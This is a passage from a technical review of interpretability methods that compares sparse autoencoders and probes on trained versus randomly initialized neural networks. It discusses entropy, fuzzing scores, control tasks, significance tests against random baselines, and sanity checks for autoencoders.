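where *pᵢ* is the share that falls on token *i*. If a latent is active only on "record", its one share is 1 and the entropy is 0. Suppose another latent has a total activation of 20 on "funeral", 10 on "grave" and 10 on "memorial". The shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, and the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Eight tokens with equal shares would give 3 bits. The example latents that the team published never exceed 0.74, even when they respond to many words, so the published values are presumably on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

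Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, stayed low throughout in the random models, and was always high in the control.

The final version of the paper gives the score and entropy of two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers of the largest model, or 16 latents for each version of the model. The table averages the scores and entropies separately for the first four and last four of these layers.

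| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Original initial weights | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Redrawn weights | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Redrawn, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Noise-input control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

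Each figure is based on eight latents, so small differences aren't meaningful. Still, the trained model's latents in the late layers score lower on average than those of all three random models and have several times the entropy.

The reason seems to be that latents that respond to many tokens are harder to explain. Heap and colleagues found that scores fell as entropy rose across the three random versions. Only three of the 48 published latents from random models have an entropy above 0.2, and the two highest of these score just 0.62 and 0.66. The link was weaker in the trained model because it had a group of latents with both high entropy and high scores, which the random models lacked.

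Two of the published latents, both from layer 16, show the difference. The first, from the random model with trained embeddings, has an entropy of 0.001 and a score of 0.969. It is active on "record", whether the text mentions a record of publications, a concise record or a record number of barrels of oil. The second, from the trained model, has an entropy of 0.414 and a score of 0.957. Llama generated the explanation "numbers often used as identifiers, counters, or other reference values" for it. In the published passages, it is active mostly on house numbers in European addresses, such as the 4 in "Hallenbadweg 4".

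The scores are almost equal, but the second latent requires the model to use the words before the number. The explanation is also much vaguer than it could be, but this hardly lowered the score.

Entropy is a crude proxy for how abstract a latent is. The control had some of the highest values, and its latents mean nothing. A latent that responded to "record" only when it meant a music album would have an entropy of zero, even though picking out that sense requires context. Pythia also treats "Security" and "security" as separate tokens, so a latent for one word can have a higher entropy just because of capitalization. Heap and colleagues say that entropy does not measure abstractness directly, but it works well as a check for single-token latents, which are the main subject of the dispute.

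### Why the random latents look the way they do

The earlier example of five words in three dimensions would lead us to expect single-token latents, because an autoencoder with more latents than tokens can assign a latent to most tokens. The attention layers mix in some information from neighbouring words, but with random weights they do so unsystematically, and the token itself remains the easiest thing to recover.

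Many of the published latents from random models also respond to a few unrelated words. According to its explanation, one responds to "core", "climbing", "bot" and "filtration". Another responds to "almost", "encouraging" and "mystery". Similarly, in the example, "ran" almost set off the reader for "dog" because their random vectors happened to point in similar directions. Such a latent correctly reflects which vectors overlap, but the overlap has no meaning. The explanations give it one anyway. Llama described the first set as concepts that include "physical activities, artificial intelligence, and processes of separation or purification", and the latent still scored 0.922.

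Some explanations do not fit the published passages at all. One latent from the fully redrawn model is active in its published passages on the word piece "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez", but its explanation is "polite expressions of gratitude", with a score of 0.946. Llama may have seen other passages in which the latent responded to a word such as "thanks". Or the judge may have picked out correct examples without much help from the explanation, for instance by noticing that the same word piece was marked repeatedly. The published pages don't show which happened, and the difference matters to anyone who relies on fuzzing scores. A simple check would be to give the judge an explanation that belongs to a different latent.

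The random model that kept its trained embeddings is the most informative of the three. Its published latents respond mostly to single tokens, and their average entropy in the late layers is as low as in the fully redrawn model. This happens even though its embeddings place related words near one another, which might have let the autoencoders find latents for whole groups of words, such as animals or place names. So trained embeddings do not seem to be enough to produce latents that respond to as wide a range of tokens as the trained model's do. The trained layers must have contributed something, at least when the autoencoder has this many latents. With fewer latents, tokens would have to share them, and similar words might end up sharing the same one.

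### What the noise-input control rules out

Scores in the noise-input control were close to chance, with an average of 0.49 among the 16 published latents. Llama also wrote explanations for the control's latents, and they sound reasonable, for example "prepositions and articles, occasionally conjunctions". Their low scores refute the simplest version of the unreliable-tool reading, which is that Llama can write a high-scoring explanation for any latent.

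The control is also the closest counterpart to the dead salmon in these experiments, because the words had no effect on the activations. The pipeline passed this version of the test. The random models evidently scored well because of a real and repeatable relation between the text and the activations, which supports the view that explanations of random networks show real structure.

That is still a low bar. Since the noise was independent of the text, no explanation based on the text could have predicted which tokens a latent would respond to, so the score had to be about 0.5 unless the procedure leaked information. The control shows that a latent must depend on the words to some degree to score well, but it doesn't show how much, and depending on one word at a time was enough.

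The control also shows that trained layers cannot produce explainable latents without a stable input, since all the weights above the embeddings were intact. This is expected, because the layers receive nothing like this noise during training. The control is therefore weak evidence about how much those layers contribute when they get ordinary text.

### What failed

These results reflect better on the autoencoder than suggested by the title of the paper's first version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A list of single-token latents is a fairly accurate description of what a random model's activations contain. The first version still concluded that autoencoders offer limited insight into the computational structure a model has learned, arguing that a technique for understanding learned computation should be able to tell trained models from untrained ones.

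The final version, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, is instead titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title attributes the problem to the score rather than the autoencoder. The main result is the same, and the first version had already reported the low entropy of random models. But average entropy and average score could not show whether the same latents were both spread out and well explained. The final version compares entropy and score for each latent, and concludes that average scores hide real differences between trained and random models. It also states that only transformers trained on natural language produce more complex semantic features.

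The second framing fits the evidence better, because the autoencoders returned different latents for the two kinds of model and averaging the scores hid the difference. The score itself is also defensible, since it was designed to test whether an explanation predicts where a latent is active, and "active on the word record" does predict that. But a high average is not evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model computes with. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well in words. They add that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

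Sparse autoencoders can still mislead researchers about trained models. Five of the 16 published latents from the trained Pythia have an entropy below 0.1, including one for "black" and one for "you". Researchers before Heap and colleagues had noticed that a significant share of latents in ordinary autoencoders respond to a single token. These latents are real, but a random model has them too, so counting them as things the model learned inflates the result. Their share of the dictionary probably depends on the layer, and it can't be determined from a score averaged over all latents.

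### Comparisons that did separate the models

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had already used random weights as a control for sparse autoencoders in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the study that made these tools popular. They trained one autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and another on the same model with random weights. The random model gave many single-token features, such as ones for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Other features were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code or the typesetting language LaTeX, and the researchers could not find interpretations of them that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations more structure than the distribution of tokens in the text can account for.

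These observations agree with those of Heap and colleagues, although the findings look opposite. Both groups saw single-token latents in random models and richer ones in trained models. Bricken and colleagues read the features to see what kind of thing each one responded to, so they were not impressed by single-token features. Heap and colleagues averaged a score on which such features easily do well. The difference in size between the one-layer model and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia seems to matter much less, because the larger model's latents show the same contrast.

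Reading features by eye can also be biased. The researchers presumably knew which features came from the random model, and someone who expects nonsense may give up sooner. Fuzzing was meant to remove this sort of judgement, and it did so by replacing the question "is this feature interesting?" with a question that a machine can answer, but which turned out to be much easier.

The chess experiments of Karvonen and colleagues (2024) avoid both problems. In chess, researchers can list in advance the properties that a good dictionary should contain, such as "there is a knight on f3", and compute whether each is true of any given position. They can then check whether any latent is active exactly when the property is true. No language model has to write or judge an explanation, and a latent gets no credit for being easy to describe.

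Single-token latents would do badly on such a test. The chess model reads each game as a string of characters, so a latent for one token is a latent for one letter, digit or symbol. Whether a knight stands on f3 depends on all the moves so far, so a model has to combine many characters to represent it. On this account, the trained chess model did much better than the random one because the tested properties take computation to represent. Heap and colleagues' explanation, that useful chess concepts need not be rare, is compatible with this one. Distinguishing the two would require testing language models on a list of properties that depend on context.

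A more recent control used language models but not autoencoders. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) propose a way of finding concepts without training anything. They ignore the size of each number in the residual stream and record only whether it is positive or negative. For a concept such as animals, they collect up to 50 example tokens and look for dimensions whose sign separates these tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. If a dimension is positive for a share *p* of the animal tokens and a share *q* of the others, its score is

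(1 + |p − q|)/2

A dimension that is positive for 95% of animals and 40% of other tokens scores 0.775. The threshold is 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of 50 percentage points between the two rates. The researchers ran this test on 175 concepts in three open language models, then repeated it on random versions of the same models.

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random | Concepts above the threshold in the random model |
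|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

A random model can score 0.6 without having weak versions of these concepts, because the method takes the best of thousands of dimensions and some will separate any set of tokens by luck. When Nalagatla and colleagues tried random sets of 50 tokens in the trained models, the best dimension often scored close to 0.65. The random Qwen and Gemma models scored below that level, and the random Mistral only slightly above it. A search that used no list of concepts and started from 200 tokens per model found nothing in the random Qwen and Gemma models. In the random Mistral, it found a single group that contained "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

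Nalagatla and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem with autoencoders does not carry over to their method. Their measure separates trained from random models much more clearly than fuzzing does, but it also measures something different. A latent can score well on fuzzing by responding to "dog" alone, whereas this test requires dozens of different tokens to share a sign. In a random model, as with the animal detector in the five-word example, "horse" is no more likely than "seven" to share a sign with "dog". Almost any fully random language model would therefore fail this test, even if it carried a lot of information about individual words.

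The random models also lost their trained embeddings, and this loss alone may account for most of the difference. In the trained Gemma and Qwen models, the method found all 175 concepts in the embedding table, before any layer had processed the input. A network with random layers and a trained embedding table might therefore pass many of the same tests. Heap and colleagues included such a network in their comparison. Nalagatla and colleagues did not, so their control shows that the concepts come from training but not whether the layers had to learn them. They also used only one random seed per model.

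## How much of a probe's success comes from training

The sign test left open whether a model's layers had to learn its concepts or its trained embeddings already contained them. Probes can help separate such possibilities, because the researcher chooses the property in advance and scores the probe by its accuracy. A probe's success may come from the input, the architecture or what the network learned. Training the same probe directly on the input shows how much the input alone provides. Passing the input through a random network of the same design adds the effect of the architecture, and any further gain from the trained network should come from training.

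According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), many of these controls date from between 2016 and 2019, when research on probes flourished.

### What an untrained encoder already provides

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into one list of numbers. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues tested which properties of a sentence probes could predict from such lists. For each of ten properties, they trained a small neural network as a probe on 100,000 sentences and tested it on 10,000 others.

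The table covers six of the properties and one encoder, an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the highest value each unit reaches. The untrained version has random weights, but it still receives published fastText word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a lot of text. The part of the probe's success attributed to the input therefore includes any effect of that earlier training.

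| Property to predict | Always guessing the commonest answer | Average of the word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 50.0% | 82.1% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.0% | 50.8% | 70.6% | 73.7% |
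| Whether a different word has replaced a noun or verb | 50.0% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| The sequence of main phrases in the sentence | 5.0% | 68.1% | 71.8% | 81.9% |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5% | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% |

For tense, the word vectors account for nearly all of the probe's success. The team made sure that no main verb appeared in both the training and the test sentences, but the other verbs in a sentence usually indicate the main verb's tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence.

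An average of word vectors ignores word order, so a probe can't use it to detect whether two adjacent words have been swapped. The untrained encoder does much better because it processes the words in order, and training it adds only about three points. When the task is to identify the sequence of main phrases, training adds ten points.

More surprisingly, the untrained encoder did as well as the trained one at detecting replaced words. One altered sentence ends "if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy", and a random network presumably has no information about whether "spoonful" fits there. Conneau and colleagues suspected unknown biases in the architecture. The probe may instead have picked up a side effect of how the team chose the replacement words. In a preliminary comparison with human judges, the untrained encoder's probe classified 83% of the sentences as altered,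 and its mistakes, unlike the humans', made no obvious sense.

Training made it much harder for a probe to identify which words a sentence contained. Without the untrained encoder's higher score for comparison, the trained encoder's 58.3%, against a chance level of 0.1%, would look like evidence that the encoder had learned to represent those words.

The gain from training also depends on how well the random network performs. For the sequence of main phrases, an untrained convolutional encoder reached only 47.5%, well below the score from averaging the word vectors. After the same translation training it reached 77.6%, a gain of 30 points, which is three times the LSTM's. But the two trained encoders ended up only about four points apart. The convolutional encoder's larger gain mostly reflects its lower starting score and doesn't show that it captures more information about phrases.

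### Probes that memorise

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task on its own. Given enough examples, it can memorise that "the" is an article and "dog" is a noun, and then it only needs to recognise the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word a random label. For example, every "dog" might get tag 17 and every "ran" tag 3, out of the 45 tags in the real task. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The measure they proposed is

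selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, an early language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe on the first layer got 97.2% of the real parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random tags, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising the random ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

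Selectivity can also distinguish a trained network from a random one when probes are about equally accurate on both. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word embeddings. But the random tags were easier to learn from the untrained network, where selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the second layer relied less on recognising individual words and so must have used something the representation had gained.

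Training clearly changed the representation here. But it may not have added information about parts of speech, because the trained word embeddings may already have placed nouns near other nouns. A layer that kept those groupings but made the individual words within them harder to tell apart would also have high selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection, questioning the assumption that random tags can't be in the representation. Its probe, which prompts the language model, got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By the usual rule, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment had suggested the opposite. The tags are random, but they depend on the word's identity, which nearly every representation contains. So a high score on random tags may show that the network makes words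 easy to recognise, not that the probe is too powerful.

A good control therefore has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes read activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predict which ones will restore the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by working out the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so working out the position gives a probe no advantage over this control. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, but it does not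 show that the information came from the model's training.

### Testing against many random networks

One random network is a weak comparison, because another draw might score higher or lower. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes a significance test with many draws. The researcher makes *B* random networks, trains the same kind of probe on each, and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network. If that number is *k*, then

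p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself. If training had no effect on the score, the trained network would be one more draw, and each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to rank first. The trained network would then rank first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest *p* the test can give, however far ahead its score is.

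| Random networks that score at least as high | p with 20 random networks | p with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.0495 |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.059 |

If there are 20 random networks, the trained network must score higher than all of them to get a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, it can still get below the threshold if up to four score as high or higher.

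A small *p* shows that the trained network would be an unusual draw from that set of random networks. The gain may still be small, because the test uses only ranks. If 100 random networks score between 70.0% and 70.2%, a trained network with 70.3% gets the smallest possible *p*. A small *p* also does not show what training improved. The trained network may represent the property itself or something correlated with it, or its activations may just be easier for a probe to work with.

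Researchers usually probe every layer, which brings back the problem of multiple tests from the dead salmon study. BERT's base version has 12 layers, so the simplest correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, to about 0.004. Getting a *p* that small takes at least 239 random networks, so 100 aren't enough. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network takes only one test, so it needs fewer random networks.

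### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. In the first task, a linear probe predicted whether a film review was positive from BERT's activations, averaged over each review. The probe was trained and tested on 1,000 reviews using ten-fold cross-validation. It did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks at any layer. If the threshold was 0.05, then at each layer at least five of the 100 random networks must have matched or beaten the trained one.

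A random BERT can do this because reviews contain words such as "awful" and "wonderful". Even if each word's vector is random, the average over a text carries some information about which words occurred, and the probe can learn which words go with a good review. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained model's advantage tended to grow in the later layers, and 1,000 texts may be too few to detect a gain of a few points. The test also covered only what a linear probe can read from an average, and averaging mostly loses distinctions such as "not good" versus "good".

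The second task was to identify parts of speech from the activations for individual words, using 500 sentences from the standard CoNLL-2003 collection. The trained BERT's accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier studies, and only these layers did significantly better than the random networks. Even there, the trained BERT beat the random networks by much less than it beat always guessing the most common tag.

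*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of this information is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so a trained layer can hold plenty of it and still do no better than a random one. The significant advantage in the middle layers suggests that training added something there beyond what the words provide.

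For the third task, the researchers took place names from a dataset by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) and used a probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160m. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounted for. The random networks in this experiment kept the trained embeddings, which is necessary for a claim about the layers.

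The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. This is plausible because parts of place names, such as "San" or "ville", are more common in some regions than in others, and the embeddings may also reflect which places texts mention together. After the random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones at first, and by the final layers the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random average.

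That figure is so large partly because the random networks' scores were similar. If their R² had a standard deviation of only 0.004, for example, a lead of 0.1 would be 25 standard deviations. The corresponding *p* would still be 0.0099.

The paper concludes that Pythia learns to encode space beyond the geometry of its embeddings. To support this, the trained layers have to score higher than both the random blocks and the embeddings. Blocks that passed the embeddings along unchanged would keep an R² of 0.45 and score 0.07 higher than the random blocks without computing anything about geography. Random blocks are still a good control for what an untrained architecture does to the information.

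### Readable, learned and used

Whether to subtract the random network's score depends on the claim. Suppose a hospital stores a language model's activations and wants to know whether someone could use them to identify patients' illnesses. If a probe identifies the illness correctly 90% of the time, that is a privacy problem, even if a probe on a random network would also score 90% and the difference would be zero. For claims about what someone can read from the activations, the relevant comparison is between the probe's accuracy on new data and the accuracy of guessing.

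If the claim is that the model learned to recognise illnesses, the probe's gain over the random network is much more relevant than its raw score. A score of 90% would be poor evidence for that claim, because the names of illnesses and drugs in the text could account for all of it. This is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the gain over the random network the quantity of interest.

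The gain is only an estimate of what training contributed. A trained network can reach the same score as a random one by different means, as ELMo's second layer probably did. Small gains are also hard to detect when the random network already scores close to 100%. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that untrained LSTMs almost matched trained ones at predicting parts of speech when the probe had many examples, but fell well behind when it had few. Testing with only the full set of examples would have underestimated the effect of training.

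Even a large gain doesn't show that the network uses what it learned. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that probes can find properties that a model's activations encode but that the model doesn't use for its task. Gender was such a property in the earlier example with "The man" and "The woman". Comparison with a random network can't show whether a property is used, because a property may be learned and readable but unused. Intervening to remove the property tests this more directly.

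### Random baselines for time-series models

Some of the clearest recent comparisons of trained and random models outside language come from models of time series, such as sensor readings or daily sales. Developers train these models on large collections of unlabelled series, then reuse them for other tasks. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) tested seven such models on up to 27 datasets each. They kept each model's weights fixed, trained four kinds of classifier on its activations, and did the same with five randomly initialized versions of the model.

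Training raised the average accuracy of each of the seven models, but the mean gain was only 2.58 percentage points, from 66.4% to 68.9%. The trained model was more accurate than its random versions in 127 of 183 single-dataset comparisons, equally accurate in 3 and less accurate in 53. Some differences were large in either direction. For the model MOMENT-Small, training raised accuracy from 52.5% to 74.0% on a dataset of worm movements, but lowered it from 48.8% to 27.0% on one of hand movements.

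After a correction for testing seven models, only NuTime had a statistically significant advantage. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim warn that this does not make the other six equivalent to random networks. MOMENT-Small, for example, had an average accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 68.0% for its random versions. Those versions differed from one another by only about 0.2 points, so training almost certainly improved the model's average on these datasets. It is less certain that training would help on a new dataset, because the test of whether the advantage was consistent across datasets gave a corrected *p* of 0.066. Comparing the trained model with random networks tests only for improvement on these datasets, and with five random networks it could never give a *p* below 1/6.

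ROCKET, a simpler method that applies random convolutional filters and trains only a classifier on top, did better than all seven models. It averaged 75.4% on the 24 datasets that every method completed, while the best of the trained models reached 73.1%. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the models' scores are averages over four classifiers, some of which may have suited them badly. Still, it suggests that well-chosen random features are a serious competitor for this kind of task.

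*Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025), which covers optical measurements of the pulse, uses a more precise control for some of its models. It compares the trained network with the exact random weights from which training started, so both share the same random initialization. It also leaves out 30 of 45 regression tasks on which no trained version of the MOMENT models could predict anything. This is sensible because a difference between two failures means little, but it would also exclude any task on which only the random network succeeded, which could make training look better than it is.

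*When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) added a probe that reads the raw series, to separate the effect of the input from that of the architecture. The task was to rank 64 future days or hours by how likely they were to contain an event, such as a sale. A score of 0 means a random order and 1 a perfect one. Across six models and five datasets, the trained version beat the random one in 26 of 30 cases, and all four exceptions involved a model called Timer.

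On grocery sales, a linear probe scored 0.167 on the raw series, 0.172 on the random Timer's activations and only 0.135 on the trained Timer's. The input accounts for nearly all of the random network's success, and training made the events harder to predict from the activations. Schoess and von Wangenheim found that the trained Timer recorded how often events had recently happened more accurately, but exactly when they happened less accurately. This fits the lower score on grocery sales but does not explain why training helped on taxi pickups.

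Raw input can be an unfair control as well. In the taxi data, the models' activations beat the raw series by a median of 0.087. The models rescale each series individually, but the probe on the raw series used averages from a different year. When the researchers fitted that probe on data from the test year, its score rose by 0.086, almost the whole difference. The random models were the better control here because they rescale their input the same way as the trained ones. The trained models still beat them by a median of 0.094.

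The size of that gain again depended heavily on the random networks. On the taxi data, the trained models scored between 0.218 and 0.235, while the random ones ranged from 0.028 to 0.201. Ranking the models by gain would therefore mostly rank them by how badly their untrained versions did. Schoess and von Wangenheim recommend reporting both scores next to the difference, which avoids this problem.

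A probe can also do badly on a random network because the activations are hard to learn from, even if they contain the information. In Norton's Pong agents, whose random layers passed nearly identical inputs to the trained layers, only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in the first trained layer were still active at the end of training. Subtracting the average screen raised this to between 59 and 63. A probe with ReLU units could fail in the same way on a random network, which would make the effect of training look larger than it is. Centring the activations before training the probe takes almost no extra computation and removes much of this risk.

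## Experiments that could tell the readings apart

Most comparisons so far have changed the network but kept the same tool. If both networks get the same score, the score may not track the model, or the networks may share the structure that the tool reports. Repeating the comparison on another network does little to decide between these two readings. They predict different results for experiments that change the tool, its random seed, the mechanism inside the network, or the activations themselves.

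### Dividing a score between input, architecture and learning

In this invented example, a researcher trains sparse autoencoders on three networks and scores them with an automated interpretability test on which guessing would get 0.50. The scores are 0.80 for a trained language model, 0.78 for a random one, and 0.52 for the random one when every token gets fresh noise in place of its embedding.

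Training seems to have added 0.02 and a stable input 0.26, which suggests that nearly everything the score measures was already in the text. The comparison doesn't measure how much the architecture contributed, because all three networks have the same one. The remaining 0.02 of the trained model's 0.30 lead over guessing could be sampling error. To measure the architecture's share, the researcher would also need a score for the random embeddings before any layer has processed them. If that score were 0.75, the random layers would have added 0.03.

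The shares for input and learning are meaningful only if a stable input raises the score by the same amount whatever the weights. To check this, the researcher also has to run the trained model on noise inputs. The table shows two possible results, also invented.

| Weights | Noise inputs | Ordinary text | Gain from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Trained, if the effects add up | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
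| Trained, if they do not | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

In the last row, training adds 0.14 on noise but only 0.02 on text, so the share of the rise from 0.52 to 0.80 credited to learning depends on which change is made first. Switching to text before training credits the input with 0.26 and learning with 0.02, while training first credits each with 0.14. Both breakdowns are equally correct, so there is no single correct amount to credit to learning.

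Real effects could easily not be additive. For example, trained layers respond to patterns in text, so they may contribute nothing when the input is noise. That would fit the near-chance scores in the noise-input control of Heap and colleagues.

Even a real gain of 0.02 in the average score can hide a large change. For example, every latent in the random model might respond to a single word and score 0.78. In the trained model, half the latents might respond to single words and score 0.90, while the other half depend on context and score 0.70. The average would rise only to 0.80, even though training had replaced half of the single-word latents with context-dependent ones. Token entropy would reveal this change.

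### What each reading predicts

| Experiment | Prediction if the tool or its score does not track the model | Prediction if the tool reports real structure |
|---|---|---|
| Fix part of the tool at random values and keep the model trained | Scores stay about the same | Full training wins, above all on tests that use the latents' directions |
| Refit the tool with new random seeds | Each fit returns different latents with equally good scores | The same latents come back, or at least the same subspace |
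| Plant a known mechanism | The tool misses it, or the score prefers something else | The tool returns it, and in an untrained network finds only what the input and architecture supply |
| Edit a latent in a random network | The latent's explanation predicts the effect no better than another latent's explanation | The explanation predicts the effect on new inputs |
| Repeat the analysis at training checkpoints | Scores and explanations stay level while the model's abilities change | Single-word latents are there from the start, and others appear as the model learns |

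The results may support different readings, because a tool can find real structure even when the score people use to judge it is worthless.

### Randomising part of the tool

Heap and colleagues randomised the model and trained the tool as usual. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead used trained language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and left part of the tool random. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which sets how active each latent is, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction and rebuilds the model's activations by adding up the directions of the active latents. The team froze the encoder at its random starting values in one version and the decoder in another, and trained the rest. In a third version, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction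 stayed at 0.8 or above.

The table gives the results for one common type of autoencoder in a middle layer of Gemma, averaged over three seeds. The probe in the third column uses a single latent to predict a property, such as whether a review is positive, and guessing would score 0.50.

| Version | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
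| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for full training. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures can't confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders in general.

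The conclusion is convincing for the one-latent probe, where the gaps are often no larger than the variation between seeds. The claim that the random baselines "match" full training is weaker. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest on most measures, but its directions are only partly fixed, and the two fully frozen versions do much worse on explained variance and causal editing. Across three layers in the two models and two types of autoencoder, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

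Causal editing is the most informative measure here because it changes what the model does. In a test called RAVEL, researchers encode the word "Paris", replace some latents' values with those for "Tokyo", and let the model continue. A good edit moves Paris to Japan in the model's answers but keeps French as its language. The score averages success at changing the first fact and preserving the second, so an edit with no effect would get about 0.5. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.22 above that level, and those with a frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. Random directions therefore lost most of the benefit, as the real-structure reading predicts. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, the gap shrank to 0.05 or less, but even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, so there was little benefit to lose.

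The soft-frozen decoder edited as well as full training did, but this is weak evidence that near-random directions are good enough, because a soft-frozen latent can still learn a good deal about the model. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any one feature at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and even the closest of the autoencoder's 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with that feature.

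When the team raised the limit to 0.9 and then 0.95, the highest possible cosine with such a feature fell to 0.44 and then 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 at a limit of 0.9, 0.68 at 0.95, and roughly 0.55 when the directions were completely frozen. The first two drops are small compared with the variation between seeds, but the last is not.

The high interpretability scores have a second possible explanation. These scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. In the versions with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder still learned from the model's activations, so its latents can respond to real patterns whatever their decoder directions. A frozen encoder computes random sums of structured activations, and some of these sums will separate rare features by chance, as the random ReLU units did in an earlier example. High scores from a random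 tool, like those from a random network, could therefore reflect either a poor metric or real structure.

Korznikov and colleagues ran these three baselines only on trained language models. Running them on a random transformer would help show whether the directions an autoencoder learns there are worth interpreting. If full training beat frozen directions on that network too, the autoencoder would have found directions that reflect the network's activations. Otherwise, there would be little reason to interpret them.

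### Refitting with new seeds

A fully trained autoencoder also starts from random values. If its latents are features of the network, training it again from different starting values should produce the same latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on activations from GPT-2, an older open language model. They gave every autoencoder the same data in the same order, so only the starting values differed.

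Two latents counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Unrelated directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so accidental matches are practically impossible. For each latent in one run, the team counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. They called the latent stable if at least 95% of those runs did and unstable if at most 5% did.

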